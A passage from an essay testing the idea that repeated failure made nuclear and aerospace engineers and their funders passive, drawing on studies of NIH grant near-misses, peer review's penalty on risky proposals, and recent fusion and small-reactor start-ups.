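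Narrowly missing a grant led to a 12.6 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years. But over the next five years, 16.1 per cent of the papers by those who stayed were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers. The departure of weaker scientists doesn't seem to explain this difference. When Wang and colleagues removed enough of the least successful winners to make the two groups shrink equally, the scientists who had missed a grant still did better.

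The remaining scientists in both groups published about the same number of papers each. Even if those who left produced nothing, the total number of highly cited papers from the near-miss group, relative to the winners, was roughly

(1 − 0.126) × (16.1 ÷ 13.3) ≈ 1.06

so the setback does not appear to have reduced the group's output.

This shows that a single failure doesn't necessarily make people give up, but engineers in regulated fields were in a different situation. A scientist who narrowly missed a grant could improve the application and had a reasonable chance next time. In 1985, no American utility would buy a new reactor, however much its designer improved it, so the designer was more like the dogs that could not stop the shocks.

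Failure did lead to more failure in another funding competition. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study in which applicants just above the funding line later received more than twice as much money as those just below it. This was partly because rejected applicants stopped competing, although the winners also had more resources for writing applications.

### How grant reviewers treat risk

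Thiel's claim that funders reward small, safe steps has better support. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined renewal decisions for more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. The NIH renewed riskier projects at markedly lower rates by all four of the paper's measures of risk, one of which was how far a scientist had moved from earlier work. The penalty was larger for new investigators. Azoulay (2023) had proposed checking whether the penalty also applies to first applications.

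Experiments suggest the same. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 researchers at an American medical school each score 15 randomly assigned proposals. Scores rose with novelty at first but fell for the most novel proposals. The study could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average. *Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) found that a proposal's risks affected reviewers' scores more than its strengths did, although it used mock reviews.

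Scientists aren't always so cautious. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) found that scientists value proposals on which reviewers disagree. *Is novel research worth doing?* found that reviewers at 49 journals did not substantially disfavour novel papers.

None of this research shows that past failure made the reviewers cautious. Medical research had many major successes between 1980 and 2015, and the NIH still penalised risk, so funders can be cautious even when a field isn't helpless. The findings also apply only indirectly to reactor and aircraft companies, which depend more on investors and customers than on grant panels.

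Success may encourage risk taking, as the revised theory suggests. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study of European Research Council grants in which early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to take up risky research, but senior winners were not. However, a grant provides money as well as encouragement, and risky research is easier with money.

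### How long bad experiences last

Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock market returns were less likely to own shares, although they could have looked up the longer record. Recent returns affected them most, but returns from decades earlier still had some influence.

The severity of the experience also matters. In 2017 Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau studied chief executives who had lived through natural disasters as children. Those who had seen moderately deadly disasters ran their companies more boldly than other executives, while those who had seen the worst ones were more cautious.

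An engineer who watched utilities abandon one reactor after another might therefore have stayed cautious until retirement. These studies don't show that the caution would have spread to younger colleagues or survived a real improvement in the field's prospects. In a laboratory study, *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, volunteers became passive after unpleasant sounds they could not control, but tried again once a new situation gave them control. However, the volunteers had been through only one experiment, so engineers whose careers had failed might respond differently.

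### New companies in old fields

Fusion has continued to attract scientists and investors despite more than 60 years of research without a commercial power plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which scientists from MIT founded in 2018, raised more than $1.8 billion in 2021. Neither the scientists nor their investors had waited for easier rules, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not decide until 2023 to regulate fusion machines more lightly than ordinary reactors.

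Founders in other fields didn't wait either. Boom Supersonic started in 2014, when the ban on supersonic flight over land looked permanent. Oklo, one of the companies in the government's test reactor programme, started in 2013. Students had also returned to nuclear engineering by then.

A defender of Thiel's idea can reply that many of the founders were outsiders who had never experienced the failures. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, had worked at Amazon and Groupon, and Bill Gates helped found the reactor company TerraPower. The revised theory predicts this, because people who have succeeded elsewhere should be the least likely to become passive. But some outsiders brought a fortune or useful contacts, which may have mattered more than their confidence.

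The reply doesn't cover insiders such as Oklo's two founders, who studied nuclear engineering at MIT. The outsiders also had little trouble finding experienced people to join them. Aalo Atomics, whose chief executive came from software, hired a chief technology officer who had led a small-reactor project at the Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers like him seem to have been willing to do this work but lacked a well-funded project.

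A few dozen start-ups can't show how most people in a field behave. Even among the dogs that could not stop the shocks, two of the eight later escaped at least twice. Electric utilities will be a better test, because they lost money on reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and again after 2017. Their reluctance to order is sensible while a new plant might cost as much as Vogtle. Learned helplessness would become a much more plausible explanation if other companies built several reactors on budget under the new rules and utilities still refused to order reactors that they could finance and that would clearly be profitable.
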